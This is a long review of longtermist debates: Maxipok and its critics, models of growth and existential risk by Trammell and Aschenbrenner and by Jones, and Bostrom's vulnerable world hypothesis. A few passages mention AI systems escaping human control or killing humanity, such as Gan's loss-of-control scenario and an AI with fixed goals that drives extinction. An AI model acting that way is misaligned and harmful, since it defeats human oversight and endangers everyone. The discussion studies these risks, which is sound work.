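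Dichotomy could also be true if value has an upper limit. A future with total wellbeing W might have value f(W), where f always rises but never passes a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, most futures without a catastrophe will come close to it. In a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill explained the appeal of this view by describing a large, happy and peaceful civilisation that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Humanity could reach about 10^22 stars. If value grew in proportion to the number of stars settled, it would be right to swap this civilisation for a gamble with about a one in 10^22 chance of settling them all and almost certain extinction otherwise, which MacAskill finds absurd.

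If there were a low ceiling on how good a future could be, the happy solar-system civilisation would already be close to it. Settling space would add very little, so stagnating at that comfortable level would no longer be a catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi raise several problems for the ceiling. It has to be low enough for most futures to reach it, but high enough that we have not reached it already. The value of helping people today would also depend on how many happy people lived in ancient times or live on distant planets, because their happiness would count towards the ceiling. If there are very many of them, anything we do moves the world only a tiny distance along the curve, and the curve is almost straight over that distance, so someone who believed in the ceiling would make much the same choices as someone who did not.

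Suffering is the most serious problem. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so badness probably has no floor, even if goodness has a ceiling. A future of vast suffering across 10^22 star systems could then outweigh the best possible future so heavily that even a tiny chance of it would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Defending Maxipok with a low ceiling might therefore give someone a reason to welcome extinction. One commenter under *Against Maxipok* doubts that such futures are likely, because people who can end their lives would not go on living in misery. This is some reassurance about people who have that choice, but a cruel or careless civilisation could create beings who lack it.

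The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources may be far better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If valorium is more than a thousand times better than the average of the other worthwhile things people are likely to produce, a civilisation that doesn't make it achieves almost nothing by comparison.

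The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't show that people will fail to produce valuable ones. Most arrangements aren't cars either, yet car companies make cars. What matters is how much better the best uses of matter are than the uses people are likely to choose. Evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

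MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a test of intuition. Would you give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years of no value to you? Most people would probably refuse, which suggests they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they know. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience. There was no evolutionary pressure for joy to be as intense as pain, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but cannot gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of mind might be able to feel much greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open, and nobody seems to have evidence that would settle it.

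### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, the future could have intermediate value, because different groups may control different parts of it. If one group puts 30% of all resources to the best use and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Since that share could also be higher or lower, MacAskill and Assadi infer that people could improve the future by slightly increasing the share of resources controlled by groups with better values, even without preventing a catastrophe.

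A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that having very many independent groups might restore Dichotomy. Suppose a thousand independent territories each have a 10% chance of being excellent and are otherwise worthless. Their total value will almost certainly be close to 10% of the maximum, because the outcomes average out. Nearly all surviving futures would then be about equally valuable, as Maxipok requires. But if someone could raise each territory's chance to 12.5%, perhaps by influencing the ideas that all the settlers took with them, the total would rise to about 12.5% of the maximum. The objection works only if nobody can influence what the territories have in common.

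The other general objection is that we are unsure about all of this. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who gives some probability to Dichotomy and some to a smooth range of futures should, overall, expect many futures in the middle. The world-government example shows how much confidence Maxipok can require. If you were 80% sure that the 5% loss would make no difference in the long run, you would still expect to lose 1% of the future's value, which exactly cancels the gain from removing the risk. You would have to be more than 80% sure to accept the government.

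A defender could answer that we should act as if Dichotomy were true because far more is at stake if it is. MacAskill and Assadi find no good reason to think more is at stake if value has a ceiling, since a ceiling makes the best futures less valuable, if anything. More might be at stake if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, depending on how we compare value between moral theories. But then a theory on which they are 100,000 times better should get even more weight, and one on which they are ten billion times better should get more still. Unless our confidence in these theories falls as fast as the stakes rise, the expected value grows without limit and we end up acting on the most extreme theory we can think of.

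Maxipok could also be defended without Dichotomy if only catastrophes have permanent effects. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen observed that extinction is permanent, while improvements in values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in is considerably more likely than extinction this century, but Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. Much depends on whether institutions can last for millions of years.

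Even if the effects of everything except extinction do fade over time, that would not quite support Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi note that it would support preventing the extinction of any civilisation that began on Earth. If an AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that civilisation would count, so there would be no reason to work on AI alignment.

### How much room there is for improvement

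In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives another measure of how much the quality of surviving futures could matter. If, as before, the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are 10% as good as the best feasible one, the future's expected value is 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk would raise it to 10%. So would raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5%, since 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

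The table applies the same calculation to other estimates. The first three rows use MacAskill's figures, the fourth comes from Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), and the last assumes that surviving futures are already very good.

| Chance of survival | Average quality of surviving futures | Quality needed to match abolishing the risk | Gain from perfect quality, divided by gain from certain survival |
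|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 12.5% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.3% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.01% | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 77% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | impossible | 0.4 |

The results vary widely and depend mostly on the estimate of quality, which is the harder of the two estimates. A figure of 10% need not mean a miserable future, because the scale runs up to a "best feasible" future that only one possible future in 10,000 would surpass. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, stresses that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than the world today. Somebody who thinks value has a low ceiling would put the average quality much higher and get something like the last row.

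The calculation also covers only this century's existential risk. Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance cancels out of the comparison. But Maxipok covers all time. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a 50% chance of surviving all the later ones. Its overall chance of survival is then 40%, so eliminating existential risk for ever would multiply the future's expected value by 2.5. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 25% would achieve the same gain. The figure of 12.5% is therefore a fair comparison for someone who wants to survive the present danger, but it understates what a follower of Maxipok hopes to gain.

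Forethought counters that the worlds people rescue may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a quality of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a quality of 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average quality 10%. But if somebody actually prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. The expected quality of the future they save is then only 1.9%, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what we would calculate from the average quality. The numbers are invented, but a world that comes close to destroying itself plausibly has other problems too.

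### What defenders of Maxipok can reply

Much of this criticism targets a stricter rule than the one Bostrom proposed. A commenter under *Against Maxipok* argues that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. By that standard, the world-government example shows only that Maxipok sometimes fails. The commenter also says critics need to offer something that works better in practice. MacAskill and Assadi suggest concentrating on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks, but also the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. Their approach is probably closer to the truth than Maxipok, but harder to use, since somebody has to estimate those effects.

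MacAskill considers the strongest argument against prioritising better futures to be that survival may be easier to influence. One company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on AI alignment, but settling the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems would require persuading many others. Such work might also take years to produce results, and advanced AI could arrive first.

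Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. With ranges that wide, the balance could favour either side by a factor of ten. Forethought's main reason for optimism is that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, when hardly anyone worked on it, and dozens of organisations do now. It is also not always clear how to improve the chance of survival. A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, pointed out that people who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to stop developing it or to develop it before somebody less careful does.

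Defenders can also say that nearly everyone has a reason to prevent a catastrophe, and Bostrom lists several besides the utilitarian one. Existential catastrophe would frustrate the strong preferences of people alive now. It would break a chain of generations to which we may owe something, and end what the philosopher Robert Adams calls the shared project of humanity's future. Many religious people would regard it as the destruction of God's work.

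This agreement has practical value. A commenter under *Against Maxipok* thinks the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. In the debate Tremlett hosted, the AI researcher Tyler John deliberately took a cynical view, describing trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. This description is unfair to proposals such as spreading power more widely, but it explains why rivals would be suspicious.

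The last reply is that Maxipok already covers most of what its critics care about, since a bad enough lock-in is itself an existential catastrophe. A commenter under *Against Maxipok* suggests that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave humanity with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, preventing them is part of reducing existential risk.

What Maxipok recommends depends on which futures count as catastrophes. Forethought counts a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding such a future, and that nine in ten of the surviving futures are worth 1% of the best feasible one while the tenth is worth 91%. Their average quality is 10%, as in MacAskill's example. If any future worth less than 10% counts as a catastrophe, humanity's chance of avoiding one is only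 8%. A follower of Maxipok would then agree with MacAskill on working to turn the 1% futures into 91% futures, and would disagree with him only about what to call it.

This broad reading makes Maxipok easier to defend but loses much of the agreement that made it attractive. Rival governments can agree that extinction would be a catastrophe, but one may regard the other's preferred world order as a catastrophe too. The broad reading also does not help us decide whether to accept the strong world government, which leaves the future 95% as good as it would have been and so is not a catastrophe on any reasonable reading. That decision depends on how large the danger is, how long it would last, and whether people could reduce it while giving up less.

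## Continued growth as the way out of danger

A strong world government would make humanity safer but reduce freedom and diversity. Economic growth might make humanity safer without those losses. In the December 2024 text of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that even someone who cares only about long-term survival should often welcome technological progress that is dangerous in the short run. Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* argues more strongly that stagnation is the risky choice and that growth leads to safety.

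### Passing through dangerous levels of technology

In the simplest version of the argument, which leaves out policy, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which rises without limit. Some levels are more dangerous than others. For example, the hazard rate is higher when many people can engineer viruses but nobody can make vaccines quickly than when both are easy. Civilisation passes through each level once, so its cumulative risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels.

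Suppose civilisation needs 50 years to cross a range of technology where the hazard is 0.2% per year. The crossing adds 0.1 to its cumulative risk. If progress is twice as fast, the crossing takes 25 years and adds 0.05.

Faster progress may still make the next decade more dangerous, because civilisation reaches the dangerous levels of technology sooner, and people living through that decade could easily think the faster progress was a mistake. But it cannot raise the total hazard over time, since civilisation would have had to cross those levels anyway. If that total is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration, but a permanent acceleration can make survival possible. For example, if the hazard is inversely proportional to technology and technology grows linearly, the hazard falls as 1/t and the total is infinite. If technology grows with the square of time,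 the hazard falls as 1/t² and the total is finite.

Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard never falls. Returning the world to its condition in 1924, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine, would not help either. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if the return were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

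This argument gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that anyone who speeds up progress because of it is acting on "blind hope". The argument also applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, but people can often speed up vaccine development without speeding up the engineering of pathogens.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

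Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Giving up consumption could mean paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. Let A be the most that society could consume at its level of technology, and x the share it actually consumes, so that consumption is C = Ax. The hazard rate is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

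In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share consumed cuts the hazard to a quarter. They assume that β is greater than α, so people could always lower the hazard by keeping their consumption the same and using all further gains for safety. Without that assumption, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero. They also assume that β is greater than 1, so the first cuts in consumption reduce risk the most.

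How much the planner gives up depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At consumption C, an extra dollar adds C^(−γ) to well-being. For a richer person, 1% of consumption is more dollars, but each dollar matters less, so the loss of well-being from giving it up is proportional to C^(1−γ). If γ is 1.5, someone who becomes four times as rich loses half as much well-being as before by giving up 1%, and also has a better future to protect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this kind of "pivot to safety" as a standard result in economic models that seems consistent with the data.

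Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the well-being lost by giving up slightly more must equal the value of the risk it removes. This gives

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × V

where V is the expected value of the future. If γ is greater than 1, well-being has an upper limit and V levels off. C^(1−γ) keeps falling exponentially as consumption grows, so the hazard must fall exponentially too, and its sum is finite.

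If γ is 1, V keeps rising linearly and the hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow for civilisation to survive indefinitely. If γ is less than 1, well-being has no limit and V eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard settles at a constant level. The planner keeps taking risks because there is always so much more to gain. Civilisation can therefore survive indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. When γ is below 1, faster growth can even shorten civilisation's expected life, because it brings the constant hazard sooner.

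Economists often estimate γ at about 1.5 from the choices of individuals. But Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that this estimate, which describes how people spread their spending over time, may not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

With γ above 1, risk follows an inverted U. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much to them that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, the planner starts to trade consumption for safety, and these sacrifices grow fast enough to bring the hazard down. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for income inequality. The curve gives an economic reason to believe in the time of perils, when people can already destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to pay much to avoid it.

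In the simple formula, the hazard stops rising as soon as people start making sacrifices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this unappealing, but they can remove it with a small change without affecting the long-run results.

### What the simulation shows

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses a γ of 1.5, growth in technology of 2% a year, and a planner who discounts future well-being at 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises to nearly 0.18% around the middle of this century, and then falls. The probability of surviving from today on is about 65%.

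This figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the growth rate, the discount rate and γ from the economic literature, but chose other numbers partly so that the turning point would come about 100 years after the start.

After its peak, the hazard falls so slowly that this time of perils would last for centuries. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people actually consume falls by 1.2% a year, which leaves consumption growing at 0.8% a year. The hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk still to come lies after the peak.

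A sudden ten-year jump in technology would multiply productive capacity by about 1.22 and remove ten years of danger from the curve. Cumulative risk would fall by 0.011, and the probability of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the hazard for just under twenty years, with no change in growth, would reduce cumulative risk by the same amount.

Growth does not have to be exponential, but it cannot be too slow. Suppose technology grows only as t^k, so that its growth rate is k/t and keeps falling. The hazard then eventually falls as t raised to the power −k(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1). Its sum is finite only if it falls faster than 1/t, which requires

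k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the simulation's values, the right-hand side is 2.5/0.5, so k must be greater than 5. At k = 5, technology grows 32-fold each time t doubles. Cubic growth, about the most that settling space at a steady speed could provide in raw resources, would not be enough. The table shows how much the threshold for k depends on γ, with α at 1 and β at 2.

| γ | k must exceed | Long-run fall in hazard if technology grows 2% a year |
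|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.1% a year |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.4% a year |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7% a year |
| 3 | 2 | 1% a year |

### When progress itself is the danger

So far all the risk has been state risk, so leaving a dangerous state sooner is safer. Moving faster does not always reduce transition risk, though. Suppose the hazard per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies that hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time, so without any change in policy it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, as when each of a series of experiments has a fixed chance of ending in disaster. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

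The economist Charles Jones had earlier compared growth to Russian roulette. In his model, nearly all new ideas are beneficial, but each has a tiny chance of causing a disaster. If γ is above 1, society eventually becomes rich enough to stop pursuing new ideas, because further gains are no longer worth the danger. How fast it grew before then has no effect on its total risk. Stopping makes society perfectly safe because the model assumes that existing technologies pose no danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject this assumption.

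They find that, with policy, faster growth can lower risk even when all the risk comes from transitions. Once the planner is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. The limit is this high only if safety measures protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does, unlike protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They call the analysis "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

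In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk, and conclude that it is typically positive "and may easily be high". Below that rate, people do not have to choose between consumption and safety. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay from a business website, they explain that the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

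Suppose existing technology poses a constant risk of 0.1% a year, and the annual transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate. If the transition risk at 2% growth is also 0.1% a year, then 2% is the safest growth rate for crossing a given range of technology. If it is 0.4%, the safest rate is 1%, and if it is 0.025%, the safest rate is 4%. In each case, growing faster than the safest rate increases the total risk of the crossing, although 2PM concludes that people should try to outrun risk.

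*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to a company developing advanced AI. Delay adds months of exposure to existing models, so it helps only if the company uses the time for safety research that protects against later models. In a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, developing at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control.

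The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path. Even if the research were only just productive enough to keep the danger below a fixed monthly limit without too long a delay, the risk would fall to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are very uncertain because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan considers delaying one technology while knowledge of how to make it safe continues to grow, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up or slowing down everything at once, so their results do not conflict.

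### Whether safety keeps up with growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own argument, in which stagnation is the best policy because safety improves on a fixed schedule. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a factor x that falls as 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to technology, perhaps because it depends on laws and habits that take time to mature. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Civilisation's chance of surviving for ever is then 37% with no growth, 14% if k is 0.5, and zero if k is 1 or more.

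The Kuznets curve avoids this problem by making safety depend on wealth, but it assumes somebody spends the wealth sensibly. If nobody ever gives up consumption for safety and the simulation's other numbers stay the same, the hazard rises by 2% a year, and there is an even chance of catastrophe within about 130 years. If technology stopped today, it would take about 640 years to reach the same odds.

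Real policy probably lies somewhere in between. The planner in the model acts for everyone, but a country that pays to reduce existential risk gets only part of the benefit. Rivals may also build dangerous weapons because they fear each other, however rich they are. The history of pollution suggests how much this could matter. Many rich countries cut their sulphur pollution decades ago, but worldwide emissions of carbon dioxide, which harm people everywhere, kept rising.

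Spending on safety also looks far too low. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations count for nothing. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one ten-thousandth of 1% of its GDP. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out regulatory costs and work that also prevents smaller disasters. They accept that policy failure could reverse their result, but only if it were severe and lasting.

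The argument is also compatible with regulation, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk is by making people willing to accept strict rules on dangerous technology sooner.

David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier, solo-authored version of the model. According to Harris's summary, he objected that it made risk depend on consumption, although technology plausibly drives the worst risks, and that without the link to consumption there is no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism. It does meet the objection as stated, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. But people still reduce the hazard by giving up consumption, and the model assumes that they can bring it as close to zero as they like by giving up enough.

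*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a commentary on the earlier version, offers a partial defence by arguing that ideas do no direct harm, so a civilisation that knew how to make nuclear weapons might be quite safe if it never built any. This is plausible for weapons that need large factories, but less so for a virus that one person could make from published instructions. If a hundredth of today's hazard would remain however much civilisation sacrificed, its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be at most 37%.

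### How much danger growth is worth

People also want growth for its own sake and might accept some danger to get it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger from AI they should accept. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The expected loss from an extra year of AI is then 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when it reaches ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

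With a γ of 1, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year, they should not start at all, because the first year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%.

In a second model, Jones assumes that all the risk comes at once, when people first adopt the technology. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting to adopt it rather than continue with ordinary growth of 2% a year.

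| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth little risk, because consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. Longer lives would justify much more risk. The result for longer lives depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones notes that many would disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations would accept less risk.

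Growiec and Prettner obtain much lower limits for an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. If the AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

These tiny figures depend on an assumption about how good life is now. The results imply that this assumption puts people's current consumption at about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With a γ of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Replacing 430 with six raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Under both approaches, people should accept less risk when γ is higher, but the percentages are not a reliable guide to policy.

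Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that increases with consumption under an AI whose fixed goals stop it from responding. Extinction is then inevitable, and growth brings it closer. In the simplest case, quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected lifespan. This is the reverse of the Kuznets curve, because nobody can turn the extra wealth into safety.

These results weaken the case for valuing growth mainly for the consumption it brings. Long-run survival requires a γ above 1, but with such a γ, getting richer matters less and less. Growth is then valuable mostly for the safety and longer lives it can pay for.

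### Whether a steady-state economy would be safer

Some critics reject growth as a goal altogether. The philosopher Rupert Read, a former spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, argues in *This Civilisation Is Finished* (2019), written with Samuel Alexander, that an industrial society devoted to growth is destroying the natural conditions it depends on and must transform itself or collapse. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which Read wrote with Nassim Taleb and others, argues that a small risk of ruin, taken repeatedly, becomes a near certainty. It concludes that people who want to introduce a technology that might cause ruin should have to show that it is safe.

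Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), object to treating a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. They consider this view part of a "techno-utopian" outlook that most people do not share, and want researchers to study extinction separately from any particular vision of a good future. They also think stopping dangerous technologies should be a real option, and that such questions should be decided democratically.

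These are reasonable objections to assuming that growth is good. Someone who doesn't value an enormous future has little reason to agree with Bostrom that a contented plateau is a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not rely on Bostrom's view, and they disagree with these critics only about whether a plateau would last.

The answer depends on what stops growing. The economist Herman Daly, who developed the idea of a steady-state economy, wanted population and physical capital to stay constant while knowledge continued to improve. Others would also halt much of technology. The table compares several paths from today, using the simulation's formula and parameters. Today's hazard is 0.108% a year on the exact figures.

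| Path | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology grows 2% a year, with the planner's safety measures | 86% | 66% | 65% |
| Technology grows 2% a year, with no safety measures | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| Technology and consumption both stop growing | 90% | 34% | 0 |
| Technology stops growing and people halve their consumption for safety | 97% | 76% | 0 |
| Technology grows 2% a year, but consumption stays constant | 95% | 95% | 95% |
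| The same, but consumption grows 0.8% a year after 200 years | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The critics have a stronger case than the slogan about stagnation suggests. Stopping all growth today would be safer than the planner's path for more than two centuries, or for about 1,500 years if people also halved their consumption. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer to stop growth, and Read's point about repeated risks supports that choice as long as new technology is the main danger.

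But existing dangers are repeated risks too, and a society with frozen technology cannot keep reducing them. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would have to give up about 99% of its possible consumption. A planner who wants civilisation to last indefinitely therefore needs technology to improve, although consumption need not rise with it. If consumption stayed constant, technology would only have to grow slightly faster than linearly, whereas the planner's path requires it to grow as t^5.

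Keeping consumption constant while technology improves raises the chance of survival from 65% to 95%. People would give up some well-being, but with a γ of 1.5 they already have about two-thirds of the most that consumption could ever give them. As the last row shows, two centuries of constant consumption would provide nearly all the extra safety, and consumption could then grow as fast as it eventually does on the planner's path. The planner rejects this because, at a 2% discount rate, well-being 200 years from now counts for less than a fiftieth of well-being today.

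The calculation makes this look easier than it would be. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technological progress doesn't depend on how much people consume. But companies pay for much research because they expect to sell more, and if they stopped, taxpayers who never get richer might not replace that money. The formula also leaves out the gradual ecological damage that worries Read, which could mean that even holding consumption at today's level is too much.

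People would have to give up more as technology improved. After a century they could consume more than seven times as much as today, but would have to use the whole difference for safety or leave it unused. Every major country would need to do the same, because a country that spent its gains on consumption or weapons could make the others less safe.

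## Worldwide surveillance and governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks how much enforcement a civilisation would need if it kept inventing things and some of those inventions were ruinous by default. He concludes that general protection would require extremely thorough policing and a global authority able to overrule any state, but leaves open whether the world should adopt them.

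### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, none of them black. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care, and adds that inventions cannot be un-invented.

Atomic bombs are hard to make because they need rare fissile material. Bostrom imagines that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, anyone could have made a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments might have closed physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. Eventually people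 would have destroyed cities for ideology, ransom or curiosity. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This present condition has three features. States cannot watch their territory closely enough to prevent nearly all highly illegal acts by individuals and small groups. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

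"Devastation" here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies (about 1.2 billion people today), or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Such devastation need not be an existential catastrophe, since the survivors might rebuild. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks being at all confident that it is false would be unreasonable.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

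Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be one example of mass destruction coming within reach of individuals. How easy an attack has to be to threaten civilisation depends on how much harm each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

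In "safe first strike", the danger comes from a few powerful states with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not reliably destroy, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have been left fairly unharmed, so each would have been afraid to wait.

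The "worse global warming" scenario could happen without a powerful attacker. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might face 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Billions of people would each add slightly to the damage because driving a car or clearing land was worth it to them.

The remaining danger is an unforeseen side effect. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In 1945, American scientists had relied on a calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, which was correct. Bostrom limits this class to disasters that well-coordinated people would also have caused, because they too would have judged the benefits greater than the risks.

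### Four routes to stability

A civilisation could try to restrict technology, narrow the range of human motives, police individuals before they act, or govern states.

In Bostrom's view, stopping all invention would be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Selective restraint is more promising: researchers and funders could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the weapon or soon after it. This gains time, but does not help if no one ever finds an adequate defence.

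Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to carry out such attacks, would reduce this risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. Suppose one user might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, with each tenfold step equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation then varies by a factor of 8,000. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed is between half the current number and all of it, which is about 8% of the range on a logarithmic scale.

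Changing motives would help more with a first strike, where making even a few governments more peaceful could remove most of the danger. The table shows how well each route addresses each vulnerability. Bostrom says least about hidden side effects, so the last row is partly inferred from his definition of them.

| Vulnerability | Restricting technology | Narrowing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
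|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction (Type 1) | Buys time | Helps only while few people have access | Main remedy | Needed if some states refuse to police |
| Safe first strike (Type 2a) | Buys time | Helps if a few states change | Unclear; could make conflict worse | Main remedy |
| Worse global warming (Type 2b) | Buys time | Helps little | Usually unnecessary | Main remedy |
| Hidden side effect (Type 0) | Helps if somebody suspects the danger | Helps little | Helps little | Helps if leaders are cautious |

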